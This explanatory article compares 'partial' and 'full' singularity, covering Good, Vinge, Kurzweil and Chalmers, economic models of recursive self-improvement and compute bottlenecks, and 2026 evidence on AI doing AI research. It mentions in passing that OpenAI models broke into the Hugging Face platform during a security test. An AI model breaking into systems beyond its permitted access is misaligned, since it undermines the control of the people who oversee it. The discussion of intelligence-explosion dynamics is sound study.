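# Partial and full singularity: would an AI that improves its own field speed up every other subject?

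## What do "partial" and "full" singularity mean?

The technological singularity is a hypothetical period in which artificial intelligence (AI) drives progress far faster than human researchers could. In most accounts, it would begin in a single field, AI research. An AI system becomes good enough to help design better AI systems, those help design still better ones, and progress speeds up. This process is usually called recursive self-improvement.

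Suppose that within two years AI systems find training methods that people would have needed decades to find. Would medicine speed up too? There are decent reasons to answer either way. A system that can build better AI could presumably build one that is excellent at biology, and that system would pick better drugs to test. But somebody would still have to give the drugs to patients and wait to see whether they live longer, and better training methods don't shorten that wait.

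A partial singularity is very fast, AI-driven progress in only one field or group of fields, such as AI research and other work whose results are easy to check. A full singularity is the same kind of progress in every subject the AI can work on, including those that depend on experiments and institutions. Neither term is established. Earlier writers mostly discuss "the singularity" as one event, and they have used the word for at least three different ideas.

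### Three ideas under one word

The oldest idea is a mechanism that the statistician I. J. Good proposed in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He imagined a machine that far surpasses even the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, this machine would design better machines than people can, and there would then "unquestionably" be an "intelligence explosion" that left human intelligence far behind. Good opened the paper by writing that human survival depends on building such a machine early, and he thought it more likely than not that someone would build one by the end of the twentieth century.

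By Good's definition, the machine already beats people at everything, including medicine, before it designs its first successor. A machine that was brilliant at machine design but mediocre at everything else could start the same chain of successors. In that case, we could not conclude anything about medicine from Good's premises.

The mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge popularized the word "singularity", which he used mainly to mean a limit on prediction. Vinge (1993), in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, described the arrival of greater-than-human intelligence as "a point where our models must be discarded". He drew an analogy with evolution. Natural selection tests a change by letting animals live or die, while people can run many such tests in their heads, thousands of times faster. Machines that ran the tests faster still would differ from people as much as people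 differ from other animals. Vinge said he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030. He thought it might come from AI, computer networks, close links between people and computers, or improved human biology. He called superhuman intelligence the essence of the singularity, and wrote that without it we would get "a glut of technical riches, never properly absorbed".

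The inventor Ray Kurzweil (2001), in *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, argued that technology as a whole accelerates without needing a special machine to start the process, because each generation of tools helps to make the next. He estimated that the overall rate of progress doubles about every decade and concluded that the twenty-first century would bring about twenty thousand years of progress at the 2001 rate. His main example was a plot of 49 calculators and computers, whose speed per dollar doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years until 1966, and every year by the time he wrote. He too described a "rupture in the fabric of human history", but his singularity is the steep part of a curve on which growth rates stay finite, and he thought people could still make meaningful statements about what comes afterwards. Kurzweil assumed that the acceleration extends to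 all technology and claimed the same pattern for technologies from electronics to biology, but a price curve for computers is, on its own, weak evidence about the pace of medicine.

In a 2007 essay for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky complained that people blend these ideas. He argued that the three support each other in their modest forms but conflict in their strong forms. Anyone who extends a smooth computing trend to 2099, past the arrival of smarter-than-human AI, contradicts both the claim that nobody can predict what such minds would do and the claim that progress jumps to a faster timescale once those minds do the research.

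### Good's argument in premises

The philosopher David Chalmers gave Good's reasoning a form that people can attack one piece at a time. Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, distinguished AI of at least human level, "AI+" (more intelligent than the most intelligent human) and "AI++" (as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse). The argument then runs:

1. There will be AI, before long.
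2. If there is AI, there will be AI+ soon after.
3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++ soon after.
4. So there will be AI++ before too long.

Chalmers allowed plenty of time, with "before long" meaning within centuries and "soon after" within decades. Each step also holds only "absent defeaters", by which he meant disasters, a lack of will, or deliberate prevention.

The third premise contains Good's chain of machines, and it depends on what Chalmers called a proportionality thesis: a gain in intelligence always brings a proportionate gain in the ability to design intelligent systems. The thesis could fail if intelligence has a ceiling or if more intelligent systems are not better designers. It could also fail if returns shrink, so that a 10 percent gain in one generation yields a 5 percent gain in the next and 2.5 percent in the one after that. Recursive self-improvement would then continue,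 but the total gain would never exceed about 21 percent.

Chalmers then reworked the argument without assuming that intelligence is one measurable thing, which brought him closer than Good, Vinge or Kurzweil to the difference between a partial and a full singularity. His version starts with a capacity G that amplifies itself, such as programming ability, meaning that systems with more G are proportionately better at making systems with more G. If people can build a system with more G than they have themselves, G explodes. A second capacity H, one that people actually care about, such as doing science or being happy, explodes only to the extent that it correlates with G. Chalmers stressed that this correlation is a substantive question for any given H. He found it more plausible for science than for happiness, and he warned that correlations between abilities in humans need not hold in machines.

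If G is AI research and H is medicine, the puzzle about drugs and patients becomes a question about whether the two are correlated. Chalmers pointed out that the correlation can be indirect. G need not correlate with H itself, as long as it correlates with the capacity to create systems that have H. An AI researcher with no feel for biology might still build a superb artificial biologist. This is a strong reply to the view that skill at AI research can't lead to skill in other fields. But it applies only to skills, so it doesn't show that clinical trials would get shorter.

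### Words for measuring a loop

Economists have a way to measure what Chalmers called proportionality. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) starts from the *feedback loop*, in which a system's outputs today become its inputs tomorrow. Almost every technology has one. Toolmakers use good lathes to make better lathes, for example, but nobody expects lathes to improve explosively. So the presence of a loop in AI research is very little evidence that progress will be explosive, which depends on how strong the loop is.

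The measure of strength is an *elasticity*, the percentage change in an output when one input rises by one percent and the other inputs stay fixed. If a laboratory hires one percent more researchers and finds improvements half a percent faster, the elasticity is 0.5. For an output $Y$ that depends on an input $X$ as $Y = X^a$, the elasticity is the exponent $a$. With $a = 0.5$, doubling the input multiplies the output by about 1.4.

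*Compute* is the computing power that developers use to train AI, run it or test ideas about it. *Algorithmic efficiency* is the inverse of the compute needed to train a model to a given level of ability, so a method that halves the compute doubles the efficiency. Cunningham and colleagues roughly gauge efficiency by the training time needed to match the prediction error of GPT-2, a language model from 2019. Better algorithms cut that time by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026, or a factor of about 2.5 a year.

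In AI research, more capable AI helps researchers find algorithmic improvements, and higher algorithmic efficiency makes the next AI more capable. If this loop is strong enough to keep progress speeding up without any growth in outside inputs such as researchers or compute, the result is a *self-sustaining acceleration*. Good skipped over that condition when he wrote that an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow. Cunningham and colleagues point out that machines could take over all AI research without causing an explosion, if the difficulty of finding new ideas rises quickly enough or a bottleneck breaks the loop.

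A *bottleneck* is a step that limits the speed of a whole process, however fast the other steps become. Say a new treatment takes one year of thinking and nine years of testing. An AI that did all the thinking in an afternoon would shorten the total from ten years to about nine.

Cunningham and colleagues reserve "intelligence explosion" for capabilities that go to infinity in finite time. In theory, this could happen if the first doubling of machine speed took two years, the faster machines managed the next in one year, the next took six months, and so on. The series 2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … adds up to four, so infinitely many doublings would fit into four years. Infinite speed is physically impossible, as Chalmers noted. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, by Toby Ord, shows that even in the mathematics, growth can be faster than exponential without reaching infinity in finite time. That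 happens only if the time for one trip around the loop shrinks rapidly towards zero. In its milder and more useful sense, "intelligence explosion" means an AI-driven acceleration that compresses years of AI progress into months or less.

### Does the AI improve its own field, and how far do the gains reach?

Several writers have wanted a word for something smaller than the whole singularity. Singularity University, a training organisation, uses "singularity" most loosely. According to Transpolitica's *What is the Singularity?*, it applies the word to the disruption that follows when any fast-improving technology overtakes an older one, as digital photography overtook film.

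Ethan Mollick, a business school professor, coined the more careful term "narrow singularity" in *Four Singularities for Research*, an essay in One Useful Thing written when GPT-4 was a leading model. The term means a future point at which AI has altered a field or industry so much that nobody can fully imagine what comes after. He saw four ahead for academic research: in how scholars write and publish, how they do their studies, how the results reach the public, and what they choose to study. On publishing, for instance, he described AI-written papers going to reviewers who also use AI. The idea applies Vinge's limit on prediction to a single profession, and it doesn't require a machine that improves itself.

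Cunningham and colleagues include the loop that Mollick's term leaves out. In their "narrow" acceleration, AI rapidly gets better at improving algorithms, while the "broad" capabilities that matter to the rest of the economy need not keep up. This is the closest concept in the literature to a partial singularity. *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion*, from the research organisation Forethought, instead classifies explosions by the inputs that AI must improve: software alone, software and chip design, or, in a "full-stack" explosion, chip production as well. A full-stack explosion would therefore improve chip factories but could still leave hospitals unchanged.

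So whether the AI improves its own field is a separate question from how far the gains reach. Any answer to one can go with any answer to the other, and medicine looks different in each of the four combinations.

An AI that does not improve itself and affects only a narrow range of subjects is a tool. AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, greatly advanced structural biology but did not design its own successor. Such a tool can transform a specialism, but the next advance still depends on human researchers.

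In a partial singularity, AI systems improve themselves, but the gains extend to few other subjects. For example, a company's AI systems might rewrite their own training code, test each version overnight and keep whatever scores best. They would get much better at this every month, and also better at mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answer immediately. But a cancer trial that began in January would still be enrolling patients in December, and the new systems would have only modestly better ideas about which drug it should have tested.

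Gains can also spread to every subject without a feedback loop in AI research. Vinge described such a world when he asked what we should expect to see if the singularity never came. In it, people fail to automate the design work behind better computers, so hardware becomes very powerful but then stops improving. He thought this would probably look like a golden age, and that it would also be "an end of progress". For example, every hospital would get excellent diagnostic software, but diagnosis would not improve after that.

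In a full singularity, the AI systems that improve AI research also become, or build, systems that outdo human biologists, engineers and economists, and progress in those subjects speeds up as well. In medicine, this would require quicker trials as well as good ideas for drugs. Trials might speed up, perhaps because models of the human body grow accurate enough to replace some of them, but regulators would have to accept the results. Good's machine can do the intellectual part of this work by definition, but his definition doesn't cover regulatory approval.

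These combinations need not be permanent. Cunningham and colleagues accept that skill at easily checked tasks may eventually carry over to harder ones. They also describe a financial loop in which useful AI earns revenue, and that revenue pays for more chips, which are used to train better AI. Widely useful AI could therefore lead to an acceleration even if it never worked on algorithms.

### Has a singularity already begun?

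In the summer of 2026, several heads of AI companies said the singularity had begun. "We are now, like, in the singularity," Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said on a podcast on 25 July. Elon Musk had been saying the same since January. Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here*, published in August, quotes his latest version: "AI is already superhuman at many things. We are in the Singularity." Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind preferred the phrase "foothills of the singularity".

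Kai Riemer and Sandra Peter replied to Altman in the University of Sydney's *Are we in the AI 'singularity'?* (2026). They argued that a singularity has two features, repeated self-improvement and machine intelligence that exceeds human intelligence, and that today's AI has neither. Training fixes a model's internal settings, which do not change while the model runs. The OpenAI models that broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during a security test that July were identical afterwards and had learned nothing from it. Riemer and Peter also denied that it makes sense to compare machine and human intelligence overall, because the two cannot be placed on a single scale. AI far exceeds people at some tasks and is hopeless at others that any child can do.

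Much of this disagreement is about what "singularity" means. Axios defines it as the moment when machines begin accelerating their own evolution, so an AI that speeds up work on its successor would qualify. Riemer and Peter require a machine that makes itself smarter. They grant that AI models help to generate training data and write code for the systems around them, but count this as part of a training or engineering process that people start. Axios largely agrees on the facts, reporting that people still select the research goals, validate the results and run the computing infrastructure. Even Musk's description, "superhuman at many things", could fit an AI that is hopeless at others.

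A model with fixed settings cannot rewrite itself as it runs, but it could still take part in recursive self-improvement by helping to build the next model. Good's machine and every system in Chalmers' sequence design other machines, so the critics' objection about fixed settings does not apply to the older argument. The lack of a single scale of intelligence does not defeat the argument either, since Chalmers' version with G and H works without one. The objection about human involvement is better, because it bears on how strong the loop is.

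In their remarks, Altman and Musk also don't say how far the gains would reach. A singularity in Axios' sense could be under way inside a few laboratories while medicine advances at its old speed. Axios cautions that even a rapid explosion in those laboratories could take far longer to change daily life, because companies would have to redesign their work and governments would have to build up expertise. In September 2026, Cunningham and colleagues roughly estimated that the loop in AI research was getting stronger but was not yet strong enough to sustain an acceleration by itself.

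## When does an AI that improves AI research speed up its own progress?

Whether the loop in AI research can sustain an acceleration depends on two opposing forces. Better AI adds research effort, but new ideas get harder to find. Most analyses weigh the two with a model of innovation that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995. Write $L$ for the amount of research labour and $A$ for algorithmic efficiency. The rate at which efficiency improves is then

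$$\frac{dA}{dt} = L^{\lambda} A^{1-\beta}$$

The exponent λ measures how much extra researchers help. Economists usually put it below 1, because researchers duplicate each other's work and get in each other's way. The exponent β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. The growth rate of $A$ is $L^{\lambda}A^{-\beta}$, and progress speeds up in the sense used here only if this rate rises.

If β is 0.4 and the research team stays the same size, each doubling of efficiency cuts the growth rate by about 24 percent, because $2^{-0.4}$ is about 0.76. The team has to keep growing to keep the growth rate steady. Steady progress in computer hardware, agriculture and drug development has likewise taken more and more researchers.

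### What changes when AI supplies the labour

Now suppose that an AI can do everything a human AI researcher does. A method that halves the compute needed to run this AI lets a laboratory run twice as many copies on the same chips. Labour $L$ therefore grows in proportion to efficiency $A$, and the growth rate of $A$ becomes proportional to $A^{\lambda-\beta}$, which rises with $A$ if λ is greater than β. Researchers usually write this condition as $r = \lambda/\beta > 1$ and call r the returns to research effort.

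If β stays at 0.4 and λ is 0.6, then r is 1.5. When efficiency doubles, the workforce doubles too, which multiplies the growth rate by $2^{0.6}$, or about 1.52. Ideas also become harder to find, which multiplies it by 0.76. Together, these effects multiply the growth rate by about 1.15, so the next doubling takes about 13 percent less time. If the first doubling took a year, the second would take ten and a half months and the third about nine.

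With λ at 0.32, r is only 0.8. Doubling the workforce now multiplies the growth rate by just 1.25, which doesn't make up for ideas getting harder to find. AI still improves AI in this case, but each doubling takes about 6 percent longer than the last.

Automation could still have a large effect if r is below 1. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) estimate how many automated researchers one company could run. The paper's 22 authors include Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and people who work at OpenAI and Anthropic. OpenAI's computers can generate about ten trillion tokens (fragments of text) a day, and a model produces about half a million tokens on a research task that takes a person one working day. That is enough for about 20 million automated researchers, though the true number could be ten times higher or lower. The leading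 companies now employ thousands of human researchers.

So full automation might multiply research labour by a thousand or more before any feedback loop begins. Even with λ at 0.32, the formula implies that a thousandfold increase in labour would make progress nine times as fast. The pace would then fall by only about 5 percent with each doubling of efficiency. There are good reasons not to take the formula at face value for such a large jump. But r describes only how the pace changes after automation, and people who argue about r can easily forget how high the starting pace might be.

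### Estimates of r

No AI has yet taken over a whole research field, so researchers must infer r from history. If research effort in a field doubled while efficiency quadrupled, r was 2. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* made this comparison for several areas of machine learning and computer science. It found that software had probably improved faster than the number of researchers had grown, which puts r above 1.

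Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, took a similar approach to computer vision, reinforcement learning (in which a system learns by trial and error) and language models. They estimated research effort from the number of papers published in each field and compared it with existing estimates of how fast the software had improved. Their central estimates of r range from 1.2 to 1.9, and the highest is for language models. They consider it 90 percent likely that r for language models is between about 1.1 and 3.2. The equivalent ranges for the other two fields are 0.7 to 2.1 and 0.4 to 2.7, so r could easily be below 1 there.

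They don't put much faith in these numbers. A count of papers on language misses ideas from other fields, such as the "residual connections" in today's language models, which owe a lot to work on computer vision. So they also measured effort directly at one company, OpenAI, using its staff numbers and its spending on compute since late 2022. They set growth in efficiency at 1.1 a year (in natural logarithms, so roughly a tripling) and divided it by the growth in compute and staff, weighted by cost. This gives an r of about 0.96, just below the threshold. But this measure misses academic effort, and OpenAI also uses ideas from universities. If academic effort has grown more slowly than OpenAI's, the true r is higher.

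Chan and colleagues used paper counts to calculate how fast an explosion might go. They averaged the estimates for the three fields, which gives λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, and assumed that the first doubling of efficiency takes 4.5 months. Each later doubling would then take 76 percent as long as the one before, and after about 17 months progress would be ten times faster than today.

The λ of 1.40 is strange because it means that doubling the number of researchers more than doubles their output, which most versions of the model rule out. The condition for acceleration depends only on the ratio of λ to β, but the speed depends on the difference between them. The earlier example, with λ = 0.6 and β = 0.4, has a slightly higher r than the averaged estimates do, but with the same first doubling it takes about 31 months to reach a tenfold pace. It also requires algorithms to become 100,000 times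 more efficient along the way, compared with less than 400 times in the faster case, and nobody knows whether there is that much room for improvement. I would therefore read "r is probably above 1" as weak support for an acceleration, and as much weaker support for any particular timetable.

The model may also be unsuited to an intelligence explosion. Economists built it for economies in which research effort grows by a few percent a year, whereas an intelligence explosion would multiply effort by orders of magnitude. As Ho and Whitfill point out, even infinitely many brilliant researchers couldn't make infinite progress in five minutes, because they would have to run experiments and wait for the results. The model also measures research effort by the number of AI copies, with no good way to account for their intelligence. Infinitely many copies of GPT-2 would arguably achieve very little,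 but one much smarter researcher might be worth more than any number of mediocre ones, in which case the usual estimates of r are too low.

### Compute for experiments

All of this treats labour as the only input to research. But AI researchers test their ideas by training models, which takes compute. If a laboratory gets a million automated researchers but no new chips, those researchers may spend most of their time waiting for compute.

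How much this matters depends on how well thinking can replace experiments. Economists measure this with the *elasticity of substitution*, σ. When σ is above 1, a laboratory can make up for scarce compute with more thought, for example by designing better experiments or running smaller ones. When σ is below 1, the scarce input eventually limits how fast research can progress.

*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) derives the condition for an explosion in each case. With σ above 1, the condition is still that r exceeds 1. With σ below 1 and a fixed stock of chips, an explosion requires a negative β, meaning that each idea makes the next one easier to find. If β were negative, human researchers could have set off an explosion without AI, which Whitfill and Wu find implausible.

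In the borderline case, where σ is exactly 1, limited compute weakens the loop but never stops progress altogether. The relevant number is then r multiplied by labour's share of research spending. Ho and Whitfill guess that about two thirds of spending goes on compute and one third on labour, which reduces their central estimates from 1.2–1.9 to 0.4–0.63. The same historical data can therefore support an explosion or rule one out, depending on one assumption about compute.

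Whitfill and Wu estimated σ from the behaviour of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Compute became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages over that period. If compute and researchers are good substitutes, the laboratories should have responded by buying far more compute per employee. They did, and the estimate was 2.58, well above 1.

But researchers may need experiments close to the size of the best current models, because small tests may not show what will work at a large scale. Those models have grown so quickly that the price of one such experiment has risen faster than wages, even as the price of a calculation fell. When Whitfill and Wu counted near-frontier experiments instead of raw compute, they estimated σ at −0.10. The theory doesn't allow a negative σ, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, extra thinking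 achieves nothing without extra experiments.

Neither estimate is solid. Each uses only 27 data points, one for each company in each year, and the staff numbers include people who do no research. Whitfill and Wu also assumed that every company always spent a third as much compute on research as on training its models. But Epoch AI, a research organisation cited by Cunningham and colleagues, estimates that 90 percent of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went on experiments and only 10 percent on final training runs. Both values of σ could be wrong if the true ratio changed over the decade, though using the wrong ratio would not matter if the true one stayed constant.

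A direct test would be better. Ho and Whitfill suggest giving researchers randomly chosen compute budgets and comparing how much they discover. They also suggest checking how often the algorithms that perform best in small training runs also perform best in large ones.

Even a real bottleneck might leave room for a large speed-up. Tom Davidson's *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* considers a σ of about 0.83, slightly on the pessimistic side of the borderline. An unlimited supply of superintelligent researchers would then speed up software progress by a factor of about 30 and no more. To see where such a ceiling comes from, take the standard formula for research effort with equal weights on compute $K$ and labour $L$:

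$$F = \left(\tfrac{1}{2}K^{-0.2} + \tfrac{1}{2}L^{-0.2}\right)^{-5}$$

If both inputs equal 1 today, $F$ is also 1. As $L$ grows without limit, its term vanishes and $F$ approaches $2^5$, or 32. This isn't a runaway process, but at 30 times the current pace, a year's worth of software progress would take twelve days.

### Training time

Training a new frontier model also takes time, sometimes three months or more. The projection by Chan and colleagues soon conflicts with that limit. Its first doubling of efficiency takes 4.5 months, but the third takes 2.6 months, less than one long training run, and the ninth takes about two weeks.

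The projection can do this because its equation is continuous, so every small gain in efficiency feeds back into research immediately. Toby Ord's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* instead models the loop as a series of separate cycles, and calls the length of one cycle the *generation time*. Growth can reach infinity in a finite time only if the generation time shrinks fast enough. Halving it every cycle is fast enough, but cycles of 1 year, then ½, ⅓, ¼ and so on shrink too slowly, because that series adds up to infinity.

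Ord thinks it very likely that the generation time has a minimum, which would rule out infinite growth. Some loops are quick, such as an AI rewriting the software around itself in seconds. But they change only a small part of what makes an AI good at research, so their gains should soon run out. Redesigning the main training process takes months, and replacing the machines that print chips takes decades.

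He therefore expects an explosion, if it happens, to go through phases. Progress begins as an exponential at human speed. As AI takes over the research, each trip gets shorter and the growth rate climbs. Once the trips can't get any shorter, progress settles into a much faster exponential, then levels off as the AI approaches some ceiling. That ceiling might be the limit of what any intelligence can do, or much lower, such as the best performance neural networks can reach with the available data.

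Developers can shorten the wait for a better model by improving the same model repeatedly after its main training, or by using more efficient algorithms to finish a training run sooner. But a laboratory that uses an efficiency gain to finish early can't use the same gain to train a better model in the original time.

Ord also shows why it would be hard to recognise an explosion while it is happening. Suppose some measure of AI ability grew by 10 percent in one month, 20 percent in the next and 30 percent in the one after. If the pattern continued, ability would grow about 310-fold in a year but never reach a vertical asymptote, even though the first few months look like the start of a curve that does. Whether a process explodes depends on its entire future course, which a few months of measurements cannot reveal. Ord argues that an elasticity above 1 is only limited evidence of an explosion.

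### Growth spurts and the work left to people

So far, we have treated efficiency as a single number. In practice, AI will help with some parts of the work much more than others. Cunningham and colleagues show that this could produce a *growth spurt*, an acceleration that later stalls.

Suppose that training a model takes 100 units of compute, 50 for each of two necessary processes, and that AI can improve only the second. Making that process ten times as efficient cuts the total to 55 units, and making it a hundred times as efficient cuts the total to 50.5. However much the AI improves the second process, overall efficiency can't quite double. A laboratory seeing the early gains might still reasonably believe that an explosion had begun.

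A spurt can also end because an algorithm is already close to perfect. If the low-level code that runs on a chip uses 50 percent of the chip's capacity, no programmer can make it more than twice as fast. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help most where testing takes few resources, as in making a finished model run faster, and less in designing new architectures, where a proper test takes many. The work that takes the fewest resources to test may also have the least room for improvement.

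The same problem arises with tasks that only people can do. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models research as a set of tasks that depend on each other, and separates two kinds of progress. Efficiency gains let a laboratory run more copies of its AI on tasks the AI can already do. Capability gains shrink the share of tasks that still require a person. If an AI can write and run any experiment but can't tell which ones are worth running, extra copies soon stop helping, because research can go only as fast as the few people with good judgement can choose experiments. The paper leaves out compute bottlenecks, so its conditions for an explosion are, if anything, too easy to meet.

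### How much AI research does AI already do?

AlphaEvolve, a coding agent from Google DeepMind, is an early example of AI speeding up the production of AI. It found algorithmic improvements that cut the training time of Google's language models by 1 percent. That gain is small, since if algorithms triple in efficiency every year, their efficiency rises 1 percent about every three days.

The companies that sell AI say it was doing far more of the work by 2026. Chan and colleagues collected their reports. Anthropic says AI wrote over 80 percent of its approved code in May 2026, up from low single digits in January 2025. It also says the share of research and development work that AI completed with only high-level human supervision rose from 1 percent in March 2026 to 26 percent in August. OpenAI says it uses AI assistance in practically all parts of the company.

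Cunningham and colleagues give more self-reported figures from AI companies. Anthropic's engineers merged about eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Anthropic also compared its models with human researchers at choosing the next step in a research project. Claude Mythos Preview made the better choice 64 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for Anthropic's 2025 models. At OpenAI, the share of research compute used to run coding AI grew a hundredfold in six months.

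These figures all point the same way, but none of them measures how much faster research is going. Lines of code are an especially poor measure because AI can produce a lot of code that nobody would have bothered to write by hand. Even if AI did all of a researcher's coding instantly, and coding took up 40 percent of the week, the other 60 percent of the work would remain, so the researcher would finish projects only about 1.7 times as fast.

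Estimates of the actual speed-up vary widely. In 2026 surveys, Anthropic's staff reported a productivity gain of about fourfold, while technical workers surveyed by the research organisation METR reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times. People are not very good at judging their own productivity gains, and a METR experiment in early 2025 found that AI tools made experienced programmers slower.

Tests of research ability are just as mixed. An automated system has generated ideas, run experiments and written a paper that passed peer review at a workshop of a leading machine-learning conference, though workshops can have laxer standards than the main conference. AI systems generally beat people who are given 8 to 40 hours to work on optimization problems. But GPT-6 still fails some of OpenAI's debugging tasks that experienced researchers can complete in hours or days.

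### Is the loop strong enough yet?

Cunningham and colleagues used this patchy evidence to build a rough test. They measured AI ability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark results into one score, and asked how much one extra point would have to raise research productivity for the loop to sustain itself.

Their argument starts from the past, when research effort had to triple each year for efficiency to triple each year. Tripling efficiency adds about seven points to the index, judging by how scores have risen with training compute. So the loop can sustain itself only if a seven-point gain in ability is enough to triple research effort, which is roughly 15 percent per point. One point is about the difference between Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Opus 4.8, so switching from one to the other would have to make Anthropic's research about 15 percent more productive.

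To estimate the real figure, they compared Opus 4.8 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, when AI's benefit to engineers was not clearly above zero. The two models are 16 points apart. If AI now makes researchers four times as productive, as Anthropic's staff reported, each point has added about 9 percent to their productivity. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high. If the true gain is twofold, each point has added only about 4 percent. AI would have had to make research roughly ten times as productive over those 16 points to reach the threshold.

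The threshold is also uncertain, so the margin may be less comfortable than it looks. The threshold assumes that algorithms triple in efficiency each year, but published estimates range from about 1.5 times to 10 times. At 10 times a year, with everything else unchanged, it would drop to about 7 percent, below the 9 percent estimate. But research effort has probably grown faster too, now that laboratories run so much coding AI, and this would push the threshold back up. The companies could narrow the range considerably by publishing how they divide their research spending between people, experiments and running AI, but they have not done so.

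The 9 percent is also an average over more than a year, and the latest points probably helped researchers more than the earlier ones. The step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped them much more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2 did. If that trend continues, the loop could cross the threshold without a sudden breakthrough.

Forecasters disagree about how soon this might happen. In August 2025, METR asked experts and superforecasters (people with an unusually good record of prediction) about the growth of effective compute, which combines chips and algorithms. The median expert gave a 20 percent chance that its growth rate would triple by 2029, and the median superforecaster gave 8 percent. In May 2026, Jack Clark of Anthropic gave a 60 percent chance that an AI system able to build its own successor autonomously would exist by the end of 2028. These forecasts conflict less than they seem to, because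 an AI could build its successor without human help and still spend most of its time waiting for experiments to finish.

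## Can AI research accelerate while other subjects do not?

An AI doesn't need to know how to read a biopsy to make a training run cheaper, so systems that are mediocre at medicine could in principle keep improving AI research and, through it, themselves. Whether they would stay mediocre at medicine depends on how much of their skill at AI research carries over to it.

### Narrow and broad capabilities

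In Cunningham and colleagues' model of the loop, AI research can accelerate while other subjects do not. Higher algorithmic efficiency raises both narrow and broad capabilities, but only the narrow ones help improve AI algorithms further. The condition for self-sustaining acceleration therefore does not depend on broad capabilities.

Cunningham and colleagues acknowledge that the split is less clean in reality. They expect a narrow acceleration to include other work that is easy to check, such as much of mathematics and programming. This would affect the economy, but very unevenly.

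For broad capabilities to accelerate as well, a further condition has to hold. Let $E$ be the elasticity of the rate of algorithmic improvement with respect to efficiency $A$, counting every route around the loop. Efficiency accelerates if $E$ is above 1. In the earlier example with λ = 0.6 and β = 0.4, $E$ is 1.2. Now let $\varepsilon$ be the elasticity of broad capability with respect to $A$. Broad capability accelerates if

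$$E + \frac{d \log \varepsilon}{d \log A} > 1$$

The second term, the *superelasticity*, measures how ε changes as the algorithms get better, where ε is how much of an algorithmic gain reaches broad capability. If the superelasticity is zero, each one percent gain in efficiency keeps adding the same percentage to broad capability, so the two accelerate together even if ε is small. With ε fixed at 0.1, an AI's medical ability would grow only a tenth as fast as its algorithms, but that growth would still speed up. If the superelasticity is negative enough, algorithmic progress accelerates while the AI's skill in other subjects grows more and more slowly.

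A made-up formula illustrates how that could happen. Suppose that an AI's ability in medicine, $C$, depends on its algorithms, $A$, and on the medical data available for training, $D$:

$$\frac{1}{C} = \frac{1}{A} + \frac{1}{D}$$

With $D$ fixed at 10, raising $A$ from 1 to 100 increases $C$ tenfold, from 0.91 to 9.09. Raising $A$ another hundredfold, to 10,000, increases $C$ by only about 10 percent, to 9.99, and no algorithm can raise it past 10.

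The slowdown also begins early. With $E$ at 1.2, medical ability grows fastest when $A$ is 2.5 and $C$ is 2, a fifth of the ceiling. By the time $A$ reaches 100, the algorithms are improving about 2.5 times as fast as they were at the start, while medical ability is growing only a quarter as fast. Doubling $A$ would then raise $C$ by less than 5 percent, whereas doubling the data would raise it by 83 percent.

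Nobody knows whether real subjects follow anything like this formula. Cunningham and colleagues think it plausible that ordinary scaling will make AI better than people at optimizing algorithms, where computers already do well, but not in practical areas with little data. For AI capability as a whole, they estimate that the superelasticity is near zero, because scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index have risen by roughly the same amount with each tenfold increase in training compute. However, the index relies heavily on benchmarks that a computer can mark, such as mathematics problems and programming tasks, so its steady trend is only weak evidence of a similar trend in subjects where right answers are harder to recognize.

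### Why mathematics and programming train well

In the illustration, the stock of medical data never grows. In mathematics and programming, by contrast, an AI can produce its own training data by practising. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a problem many times, a program scores the attempts, and training makes the model more likely to produce attempts like the higher-scoring ones. The method needs many quick, reliable scores.

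*How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment with 200 training steps, each using 512 problems and 16 attempts per problem, for a total of more than 1.6 million scored attempts. In mathematics, the score depended on whether the final answer was right, and in programming it was the share of ten tests that the program passed. A doctor would need 1.6 million patients to score that many treatment plans this way, and even then it would be hard to tell whether a patient recovered because of the plan. A government that changes its housing policy gets one result, years later, mixed with the effects of everything else that has happened to the economy.

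This difference is likely to matter more over time. Chan and colleagues point out that AI used to progress mainly by learning from internet text and expert demonstrations. After 2028, the supply of internet text is on track to grow too slowly to support even the current pace of progress, and people may struggle to give useful demonstrations to an AI that is already better than they are. Practice with automatic scoring avoids both problems, and it suits AI research because many changes are quick to test. Biology may have to rely on slower, noisier or more expensive feedback. Chan and colleagues therefore think AI might become superhuman in areas such as mathematics and hacking long before it is superhuman in general.

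But AI research is harder to check than this suggests. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 researchers from AI companies, universities and other organizations in August and September 2025. Fifteen distinguished having research ideas from carrying them out, and they often expected the ideas to be harder to automate. Two thought the real difficulty was telling good ideas from bad ones, since an AI can already generate plenty of both. Even experts with decades of experience find that judgment hard, and a program can't score it overnight.

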